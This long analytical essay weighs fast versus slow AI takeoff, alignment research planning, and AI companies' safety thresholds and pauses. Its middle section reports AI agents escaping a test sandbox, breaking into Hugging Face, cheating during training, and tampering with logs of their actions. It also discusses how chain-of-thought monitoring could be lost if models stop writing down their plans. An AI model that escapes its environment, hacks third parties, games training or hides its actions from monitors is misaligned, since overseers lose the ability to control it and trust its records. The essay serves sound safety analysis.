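If AI speeds up design but not manufacturing and delivery, public health could be worse off than if all three were slow. AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. If design takes 30 days and manufacturing and delivery take 180, an AI that designs the vaccine in one day shortens the total from 210 days to 181. An outbreak of 100 cases that doubles every three days would pass 100 million cases in 60 days if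 nothing slowed it.

If physical work stays slow even after superintelligence arrives, people are safer from attackers who have to build what they need, but their own defenses also take longer to build. Chan and colleagues note that legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. Stockpiles, vaccine plants and secure buildings would have to be ready before superintelligence arrives, because AI couldn't speed up the work much afterwards.

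The mixed case also weakens the reason for building full superintelligence. Carlsmith points out that if physical bottlenecks are severe enough, fast AI that is only slightly better than people may be nearly as useful. If a factory takes three years to build and a slightly superhuman AI can design it in a month, a superintelligence that designs it in a day gets it running only 29 days sooner. The superintelligence would save much more time if it could find a simpler design or skip rounds of testing, so the argument is strongest for jobs where construction causes the delay. People would lose little on those jobs by stopping at a more manageable level of AI.

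### Do the problems show themselves in time?

If takeoff is slow, many more people will work on alignment. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 that this should change what early researchers do. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so people who worry about catastrophe have to do most of the research themselves. In a slow one, weaker systems misbehave first, in ways that annoy customers and cost money, so companies assign large teams to the problems they can see.

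If takeoff is slow, early researchers should look for work that industry will miss. Shlegeris had come to think that companies would implement at least simple versions of several well-known proposals anyway, such as using AI to help people judge another AI's answers. Choosing a project therefore depends on guessing what will be obvious to whom, and when, whereas in a fast takeoff researchers can simply pick the technical problem that most needs solving.

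John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed that the two worlds differ but doubted that a slow takeoff would make the danger obvious. Companies commonly train a model by having people rate its answers and reinforcing the ones they like. This rewards the model for seeming good, so it can teach the model to hide its faults. Wentworth's example was Facebook's news feed. When users disliked clickbait, the company changed its measure of success. Echo chambers lasted longer because each user was happy with their own feed, but other people could still see the problem. If a company keeps adjusting a system until complaints stop, the faults that remain will be those that nobody notices or connects with the system.

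One reply to Wentworth is that people do learn from what they see. Many became more worried about AI after using capable models, even though they had never thought such models impossible. Small disasters would probably teach them more. But industry's fixes may be too narrow to help later. An engineer who makes a self-driving car safe with a thousand special rules, such as one that makes it look at street signs, has learned little about aligning anything else.

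Leaving the work until later is also risky in practice, because even a ten-year takeoff is too short if the research takes eleven years. Adding staff doesn't speed up some research, and the people who have to apply new ideas can take decades to accept them.

### The warning shot of July 2026

Hopes for a slow takeoff often depend on a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI failure that alerts people before a fatal one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several of the company's models got out of the isolated environment where it was testing their hacking skills. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents were meant to work separately, but they began to cooperate, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the test. Some agents objected and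 refused to take part. The intruders got limited private data, and OpenAI called the incident a warning shot.

So warning shots do happen, but the earliest ones achieved little. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what was going on. The alert that exposed the whole affair came on 19 July, more than seven weeks after the first signs. A fast takeoff could have been over by then. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), a member of staff says related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later as misalignment.

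The July incident changed what OpenAI does. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

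On 20 September another model in training reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for up to 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The second escape shows that the company hadn't fixed the underlying problem, but its response time had fallen from weeks to minutes.

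The evidence partly supports Wentworth. In one training run that contributed to the main model, elaborate cheating became more common and training reinforced it. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software, so customers would hardly ever have seen this behaviour.

But the agents often wrote down what they were planning. OpenAI says that if its current monitors had been running on those tests, they would have caught the agents more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This protection could disappear if developers train models not to write down plans to cheat, because the models may keep cheating and stop mentioning it. Chan and colleagues report that some agents had already tried to tamper with the records of what they did.

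Governments have moved more slowly. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the managers who decided how to run the tests. Booth notes that state laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could legally have kept quiet. In late July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

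### Getting AI to do the research

Companies may not have to solve alignment with human researchers alone. In *Superalignment* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, described what he called the default plan. Developers would first align systems that are only somewhat superhuman. To do this, they could have AI assistants point out suspicious lines in a program too long for anyone to read, or train a model to be honest on easy questions and study whether it stays honest on hard ones. If they came to trust these systems, they would set millions of copies to work on aligning the next ones.

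The plan divides the enormous gap in ability between people and a superintelligence into smaller ones. Aschenbrenner compares people supervising a vast superintelligence to a first grader supervising someone with a doctorate. Supervising a somewhat superhuman system is more like a bright high school senior doing it. But he thought AI might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, in which case the useful, somewhat superhuman stage would end before anyone had learned much from it.

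In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" for the stage when AI is good enough to help a great deal but not yet too powerful for people to control. His *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes two feedback loops that run at once. Better AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable in one loop and the work that keeps people safe in the other.

How long the sweet spot lasts matters less than how much alignment research gets done in it. Suppose it covers two years of AI progress at the old pace. If AI progresses ten times as fast, the sweet spot lasts about ten weeks. If alignment research also goes ten times as fast, researchers still get two years' worth done. But if it goes only three times as fast, they get about seven months' worth. If they need five years' worth, it will take them 20 months at that speed, and developers would have to hold AI at the same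 level for about a year and a half longer than planned.

Aschenbrenner gives a good reason to expect alignment research to speed up less. Developers can tell whether a model has become more capable, but they have fewer reliable measures of whether it has become safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, avoided this difficulty by choosing ten failures that public tests already measure, such as deception and flattery. They had automated researchers devise training methods and data, and the best methods significantly reduced the failures while mostly preserving the models' abilities. This is encouraging, but Wentworth worries about the problems people can't see, and Chen and colleagues say it's hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI as a whole.

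People also have to check the results. Chan and colleagues warn that as humans do less of the research, they could lose the expertise to notice mistakes, and that a misaligned system could sabotage its successors. So the plan needs developers who are willing to stop and check. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are some evidence that this has changed, but most of the work was paused for only days or weeks, and the example above needs a year and a half.

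### A smaller target

The AI researchers would have less to do if success didn't require a perfect result. Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved if people have built superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits from them, and have not lost control. The AI has to be vastly better than people, but it doesn't have to be as powerful as possible. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out five stricter standards:

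- people can safely go on to build the most powerful AI possible
- they can do so as fast as the most reckless competitor
- they are safe for ever
- they are safe for at least the next few decades
- the AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection.

The last of these, which Carlsmith calls complete alignment, is close to what coherent extrapolated volition was meant to achieve. It seems to him necessary only if a superintelligence is uncontainable, meaning that nobody can limit its options, give it dependable rules such as not lying, or correct it later. Its goals would then have to be exactly right. He expects all three kinds of limit to help. This expectation is much more plausible if the gap is modest, the AI lacks precise control of matter, or other systems can keep it in check. If all four claims are true, his definition may be as hard to meet as the stricter ones.

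People could also avoid the problem by not building superintelligent agents, or handle it by using them only for a few safe tasks, such as mathematical research. Carlsmith's main reason for accepting a weaker standard is that safe superintelligent AIs could then help work on the stricter ones. But he admits that one developer's success might come too late if a rogue AI is already loose, and that a careful developer might be too weak to restrain reckless ones.

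### Slow takeoffs can also end badly

According to one argument on LessWrong, ordinary humans will probably die out or have to give up much of their humanity within decades, even if takeoff is smooth, defences work, the first powerful AIs are fairly kind, and the world agrees to protect the Earth. The reason given is that AIs that acquire more resources leave more successors. If AIs that care only about growth start with 0.1 per cent of all resources and double them every year, while the others spend some of their resources on other things and grow by half each year, the first group catches up after about 24 years. If the same growth happened every month instead of every year, catching up would take about two years.

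The argument is made with only moderate confidence, and its conclusion holds only if nobody stops the greedy AIs. Superintelligences might well see the danger and agree on limits, but they would have to do so while those that care about people still hold most of the power, so even a gentle takeoff has a deadline. The proposed remedy, a permanent safeguard powerful enough to police everyone, has its own risks. Whoever controlled it might turn out to be cruel, and a critic compares designing it now to trying to plan for nuclear weapons and the internet in 1712 after seeing an early steam engine.

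If the remaining alignment research needs 20 months, delaying an intelligence explosion by two years is enough, provided the extra time comes while AI is capable enough to help and people use it for that research. The economist Noah Smith underrated such a delay when he argued in November 2026 that the debate about an intelligence explosion matters less than people think. He reasoned that if AI would set one off in 2028, halving the pace of progress would delay it only until 2030. He also thinks a complete halt is impossible, and that human alignment research will fall behind as soon as an explosion starts.

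Smith's other point, that progress people call steady can still be fast, is harder to answer. In about three years, AI went from struggling with simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician could. At that rate it will be superhuman in most fields within a few years, even without an intelligence explosion. Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI will bring smooth change to the economy. Past technologies such as electric power often did little for an industry until they became good enough, and then transformed it quickly. A power company in a slow takeoff might therefore see little change for years, and then have to decide within months how much of its network to hand over to AI.

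## How much should one plan for a scenario that may not happen?

Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely can still have a good reason to prepare for it. In a short essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that technical safety researchers may reasonably assume a fast takeoff when they choose what to work on, because early work matters most in that case. They also concluded that people who set strategy, whether for a government or for the whole safety field, shouldn't assume one, because their decisions may change how likely it is.

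Both conclusions depend on the expectation that far more safety work will get done if takeoff is slow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think public concern could then match concern about climate change, and that the total amount of safety work might become hundreds of times larger. An extra researcher today would add very little to that effort, but a good deal to the small effort that comes before a fast takeoff. More safety work would also make people safer, so anyone who can make a slow takeoff more likely should do so.

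The conclusions are compatible because they concern different choices. A lifeboat designer should assume that the ship will sink, since the boat is useful only then, but the captain shouldn't assume this when plotting the course, because steering around icebergs makes sense only if the ship might stay afloat.

### What an extra year of research is worth

Suppose a fast takeoff has a 10 per cent chance, though forecasts made since METR's report suggest this may be too low. Suppose also that people do 1,000 researcher-years of safety work in time if takeoff is fast, and 100,000 if it is slow.

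Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work should add about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 then helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, so a single extra year is worth 100 times more in the first case. Multiplying by the chance of each takeoff gives the expected value of one more year of work now:

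- through a fast takeoff, 0.1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001
- through a slow takeoff, 0.9 ÷ 100,000 = 0.000009

The first figure is about 11 times the second, even though the slow takeoff is nine times as likely.

If alignment is ten times less tractable in a fast takeoff, perhaps because nobody can test anything on intermediate systems, the first figure falls to 0.00001 and the advantage nearly disappears. The table shows how other changes affect the advantage.

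| Chance of fast takeoff | Researcher-years if slow | Tractability if fast, compared with slow | Value through fast ÷ value through slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | Same | 11 |
| 10% | 100,000 | One tenth | 1.1 |
| 10% | 5,000 | Same | 0.6 |
| 1% | 100,000 | Same | 1.0 |
| 50% | 100,000 | One tenth | 10 |

The third row matters because nobody knows whether a slow takeoff would bring a hundred times as much useful work. If companies mostly fix faults that annoy customers, as Wentworth fears, the multiple could be much smaller.

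Comparing research with strategy requires actual chances of success. Suppose alignment might take anything from 100 to 10 million researcher-years, with each of the five factors of ten in that range equally likely. If a fast takeoff allows a thousand researcher-years of work, that covers one of the five, so the chance of success is 20 per cent. If a slow takeoff allows a hundred thousand, that covers three, and the chance is 60 per cent.

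Lowering the chance of a fast takeoff from 10 to 9 per cent therefore raises the overall chance of success by 0.4 of a percentage point. Achieving the same gain through technical work aimed at the fast takeoff would take about 585 researcher-years on top of the original 1,000. Few individuals could do either, but a government or a leading laboratory might well lower the chance of a fast takeoff by a point.

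If the chance of success in a fast takeoff is 2 per cent, a tenth of the earlier figure, the same one-point shift is worth 0.58 of a point. Matching that through technical work would take nearly 800 times as much work as would otherwise go into the fast takeoff. A lower chance of success in a fast takeoff therefore strengthens the case for preventing one and weakens the case for preparing for one.

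### How soft the estimates are

These results depend on inputs that people mostly guess. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) used the same method to compare AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. This comparison concerns when AI arrives rather than how fast it takes off, but the structure is the same. The median guesses from colleagues at the institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would fit it 1.5 times as well, and that it would get a tenth as much work. On these guesses, work on early arrival is about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10).

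But the guesses varied so much that the ratio is about 0.1 with everyone's lowest figures and about 150 with everyone's highest. Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work done today attracts more work later. Under that model, the median guesses imply that work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. He thought the truth lay between the two models and leaned slightly towards more work on early arrival.

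The rule that each doubling helps equally can also fail. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a problem that includes a large, predictable amount of routine work. If every solution to alignment needs at least 5,000 researcher-years, adding one researcher-year to 1,000 achieves nothing. MIRI's view that alignment may take several generations of researchers implies something like this, in which case the first conclusion doesn't hold.

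In a discussion under the essay by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a reader asked whether optimism or pessimism about alignment should change the answer. The reply was that it should, but only modestly, because none of the arguments about the problem's difficulty seemed very robust. That is a fair reason to avoid extreme estimates, but a tenfold difference in tractability is enough to cancel an 11-to-1 advantage, and people who have studied the problem for years disagree by more than that.

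Newer estimates are no more certain. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Unlike the earlier work, it also considers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a handful of people then seize power. Two contributors scored the future at 0.21 and 0.044 if automation came by 2027, nearly a fivefold difference. Both gave a 2035 date a higher score, by 29 and 54 per cent, but said that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have changed the ranking.

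Their practical advice is more useful than the scores. Experienced researchers who can start now should probably focus on early arrival, where people are scarce. Donors should focus more on 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The best scenario to plan for therefore depends partly on what one has to offer.

### Working on the wrong system

Early research may also not fit the AI that arrives. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought that specific safety research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. It might address the wrong risk, or duplicate work that ordinary AI research would have produced anyway. He preferred early work that stays useful whatever happens, such as recruiting people, gaining influence or learning which problems matter. An hour spent building a movement early might produce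 a hundred hours of work later.

When he wrote that, experts typically expected human-level AI to be 25 to 35 years away. The discount should be much smaller for a takeoff in 2027 or 2028, which would probably start from systems closely related to today's. It is still large for a fast takeoff in 2045, which might involve a kind of AI that nobody has invented. Someone who works on today's models to prepare for a fast takeoff is therefore also betting that it comes soon. Recruiting students helps less if it comes soon, because they may still be in training.

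### Harm from planning only for the worst case

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use neuromorphic AI, which copies the design of the brain, to show how assuming a fast takeoff can lead to bad strategy. Anyone who makes that assumption should oppose neuromorphic AI because it would be hard to understand. But this may also make it hard for AI to improve, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

Suppose a brain-like design halves the chance of a fast takeoff from 10 to 5 per cent, and also halves the chance of surviving one from 20 to 10 per cent. If the chance of success in a slow takeoff stays at 60 per cent, the overall chance of success rises from 56 to 57.5 per cent. A planner who looked only at the chance of surviving a fast takeoff would have rejected the better option. But if the obscure design also lowers the chance of success in a slow takeoff by just two points, to 58 per cent, the overall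 chance drops below 56 per cent. Ord now puts great weight on being able to read what AI systems are thinking. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says research that hides their reasoning in return for a real gain in ability could be among the most harmful ever done.

Secrecy is a more common temptation. If takeoff lasts three weeks, publishing results mainly helps rivals, and outsiders have no time to contribute. In a slow takeoff, outsiders do most of the safety work. If secrecy halved the 100,000 researcher-years in the example, the chance of success in a slow takeoff would fall from 60 to 54 per cent. To compensate, secrecy would have to raise the chance of success in a fast takeoff from 20 to about 74 per cent. Keeping a dangerous technique secret could still be sensible, since that needn't hold back much safety research.

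Racing to be first also causes harm because rivals respond to it. Ord argues that if the United States were close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong incentive to attack before the technology was ready. Racing looks like a good plan only if one ignores this response. Racing also makes a fast takeoff more likely, since a laboratory in a race has less reason to slow down when its AI begins to improve itself.

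Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned that talking about the danger could backfire, because drawing attention to the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage people to build systems that improve themselves. AI companies have since made automated research an explicit goal, so staying silent would now offer little protection.

### Would building AI sooner make takeoff slower?

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a safety argument for hurrying. In the passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on LessWrong, he said the safest combination was for AI to arrive soon and then take off slowly. He thought an early arrival would make coordination easier and slow the takeoff by leaving less of a "compute overhang".

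A compute overhang is existing computing power that AI developers can't yet use well. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If the first human-level AI needs nearly all of them, its developers have to wait a year for each further doubling. If everyone stops AI research for five years while chips keep accumulating, developers will have 32 times as many when they resume and can use them all at once, so progress that would have taken years could take months.

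Supporters of this argument can accept that a late arrival followed by a slow takeoff would be safest. But they think that combination is hard to get, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study the systems that matter once takeoff has begun. If a month of takeoff is worth ten months beforehand, bringing AI forward by two years is a net gain if it lengthens the takeoff by more than 2.4 months.

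One objection in the LessWrong discussion is that early arrival could mean a larger overhang of spare computing power. In 2023 companies were spending far less on chips than they could have, so an AI that arrived then could have earned or attracted the money to run on far more of them. Whether hurrying uses up the overhang therefore depends on whether developers also hurry to buy more chips.

In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Lovely pointed out that Altman's plans to expand chip production contradicted his own argument. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. If Chan and colleagues are right that the company's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, the overhang is already very large, and early success with products helped pay for those chips.

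Altman, too, said in February 2026 to expect "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest a faster takeoff.

Events since 2023 don't support the argument that hurrying would keep spare computing power low, though they don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. Other companies might have built similar systems a little later, with just as many chips. Releasing weaker systems early did bring some of the practice that Altman hoped for, including the warning shot of July 2026.

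History also gives little support to the fear that a pause would lead to rapid catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology's progress, its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid gains followed, though they didn't quite reach the old trend.

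The search suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled people move elsewhere while it lasts. A ban may also slow improvement in the input. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI companies are among the most important buyers of advanced chips. If a pause meant that the stock of chips doubled only every two years, five years would leave developers with 5.7 times as many, not 32. But few of these technologies could speed up their own development, as AI can, which weakens the evidence. A short pause with chip production at full speed could still be dangerous.

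Forethought reaches the opposite conclusion from Altman and expects takeoff to be slower if AI arrives later. Software research is probably easier to automate than chip production, so an early explosion would run mainly on software, the quicker of the two feedback loops. And if each improvement in AI is hard to make, both the arrival and the takeoff will take longer. This second reason explains why late arrival and slow takeoff would be correlated, but it doesn't refute Altman's claim about the effect of a choice, because a deliberate delay wouldn't make the improvements any harder.

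### Plans that survive either outcome

The numbers above are too uncertain to justify planning for only one scenario. A safer plan would work whether takeoff comes early or late. thezvi applies this to 2027, calling a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it assumes the decisive events happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

In his interview with Wiblin, Ord recommends a portfolio in which individuals specialise and somebody works on each plausible date. His *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book that takes five years to have an effect would therefore keep about 80 per cent of its expected value. After METR's report, a higher figure seems reasonable. If the chance is one in two, the book keeps half its value, so it has to be twice as good as a project that takes effect immediately.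 Some long projects, such as founding a research field or negotiating a treaty, are easily that good.

The rule does exclude a safety programme made up entirely of such projects, because that programme would have nothing to offer in 2027. It also excludes staking all the field's money and credibility on 2027. Ord worries that if the date passes quietly, the public will treat everyone who warned about AI as discredited. Governments can also focus too much on an early date. Ord says the White House considered the danger that restricting chip exports would push China to build its own industry, but was thinking mostly about AI arriving soon. By 2035 China would have had 13 years to get good at making chips. Export controls can still be part of a plan, but the plan has to cover what happens when they stop working.

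A pause that ends on a fixed date fails for a similar reason. It helps if takeoff was about to begin, but if chips accumulate during the pause, it may only delay a fast takeoff and make it faster. Ord prefers a moratorium that lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. If spare computing power becomes a worry, he suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment.

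## What do AI companies and governments assume in their plans?

The leading AI companies' safety plans allow for much faster progress, but they rely on somebody noticing the speedup in time to react. The US government has so far left most of this monitoring to the companies.

### Google DeepMind expects speed without jumps

Google DeepMind has set out its assumptions most explicitly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and that automated research could then start a runaway feedback loop. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly while the inputs to AI research (computing power, data and research effort) rise gradually.

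This assumption does not limit how much AI can improve in a month. If a million AI researchers do ten years' work in one year, a huge improvement in that year still counts as continuous, because research effort has also risen enormously. A jump would be an improvement far out of proportion to the inputs. Shah and colleagues give the example of a single step from today's chatbots to AI that makes all human labour obsolete. They think developers would very probably have failed to foresee some major problem with such a system.

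They can tolerate smaller surprises if these are rare, affect only one skill, and don't take a model from hopeless to reliable in one step. For instance, a model that suddenly became excellent at writing computer viruses might still plan too poorly to carry out a long attack.

Much of DeepMind's approach depends on continuity. The company tests models for dangerous abilities, forecasts when later models will cross a danger threshold, and prepares protections before then. If abilities jumped, tests on one model would reveal little about the next. Shah and colleagues also cite continuity as the reason they don't need methods that work on arbitrarily powerful AI. They prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave anything beyond that for later. Monitoring and access controls depend less on continuity. DeepMind designs them as if the model were a possibly disloyal employee, so they could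 limit the damage even if its training had gone wrong, though a far more capable model might still get around them.

The evidence for continuity is decent. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, and average scores across many tests rise fairly predictably with computing power. Researchers in one study that Shah and colleagues cite could forecast such scores for models trained with ten times as much computing power, though with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few tasks on which models had gone from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step, and the two they describe involved increasing computing power roughly tenfold or more. But users might discover a better way of prompting a public model, which would suddenly give everyone an ability nobody had tested for safety.

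A takeoff of months could satisfy this assumption and still be too fast for the plan. Suppose the inputs to research triple every six months and a full round of safety tests takes six weeks. The inputs then grow by about 30 per cent during the tests. If research speeds up tenfold and testing doesn't, the inputs grow about thirteenfold in that time, and the results apply to a model that is long out of date.

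DeepMind plans to have AI do most of the safety work too, so that testing speeds up along with everything else. In a fast takeoff, its plan would therefore be much like the one Aschenbrenner described, with the same difficulty of telling whether a model has become safer.

### What happens when AI automates research

Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined a point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one of two ways to reach it is for the company's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The share of research and development work that Anthropic's models complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues.

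The other way is for AI progress to reach twice the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with automation plausibly causing much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough.

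On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on the company's overall pace and the models it expects to build, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that it was uncertain about this.

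Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, records of all critical development work (which AI searches for signs of trouble), systematic alignment tests, and a published risk report that at least one independent expert reviews. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April.

The policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing a model, that their own chief executive couldn't either, and that the model has no dangerous goals. They should also allow for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if other developers don't.

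According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic used to promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument assumes that several companies stay close in capability. If one company's AI pulls far ahead within weeks, that company sets the pace, and its own protections matter most.

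OpenAI's written rule is stricter. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets a "critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself. A model reaches this threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had worked out which safeguards would be sufficient. But it also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

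OpenAI and Anthropic could both notice a fast takeoff too late. At five times the 2024 pace, waiting four months to see whether the speed-up lasts would allow 20 months' worth of progress. OpenAI's other test, for a superhuman researcher, and Anthropic's decision to count expected progress could each give an earlier warning. But Anthropic has admitted that it didn't always recognise a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

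### How much time does Anthropic's slowdown buy?

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a possible law and the steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

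As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and kept doing research. Its staff and existing models can look for better methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

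If Anthropic also stopped its research, it would lose much more time, but the world might gain less time than Anthropic lost. Suppose the leading company would build a dangerous system on 1 June and its closest rival would build one on 15 June. If the leader stops everything for six weeks, the first dangerous system arrives only two weeks later. A company acting alone can't postpone the danger by more than its lead, unless its rivals depend on its discoveries or decide to slow down too. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

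The delay could still be worthwhile because Anthropic can use it to make the model harder to steal, which is useful even if the model arrives on almost the same date. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

A waiting period does more, because it limits how quickly one generation of AI can start work on the next. In an earlier example with *p* at 1.5, software became 720 times better in two years when a new system joined the research every month. If a wait made that every three months, software would be only about 37 times better after two years. But it would reach 720 times only about six months later, because growth is so fast by then.

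Lifland's estimates for the wait follow the same pattern, as do those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model.

| Wait before a new model can do AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
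|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. When estimating the effect of the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If a company could use minor upgrades immediately, the wait would slow progress less. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't.

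### Slow down more, or not at all?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He likens Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 85, and thinks the only safe choice is to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares also want development to stop.

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Governments would use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He believes making the risk very small will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he doubts a slowdown in one country would be enough. A takeoff lasting weeks would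 strengthen his case for pausing first, because negotiators would have no time to reach an agreement once it had begun.

Christiano also advises slowing down now, but he worries that someone might steal a model while its developer has paused. The thief would have no reason to respect the pause, and the developer would have to guard the model for as long as the pause lasted. This is a good reason to improve security first and to slow down before the most dangerous models exist. It is also a better justification for Anthropic's six weeks than the calendar is.

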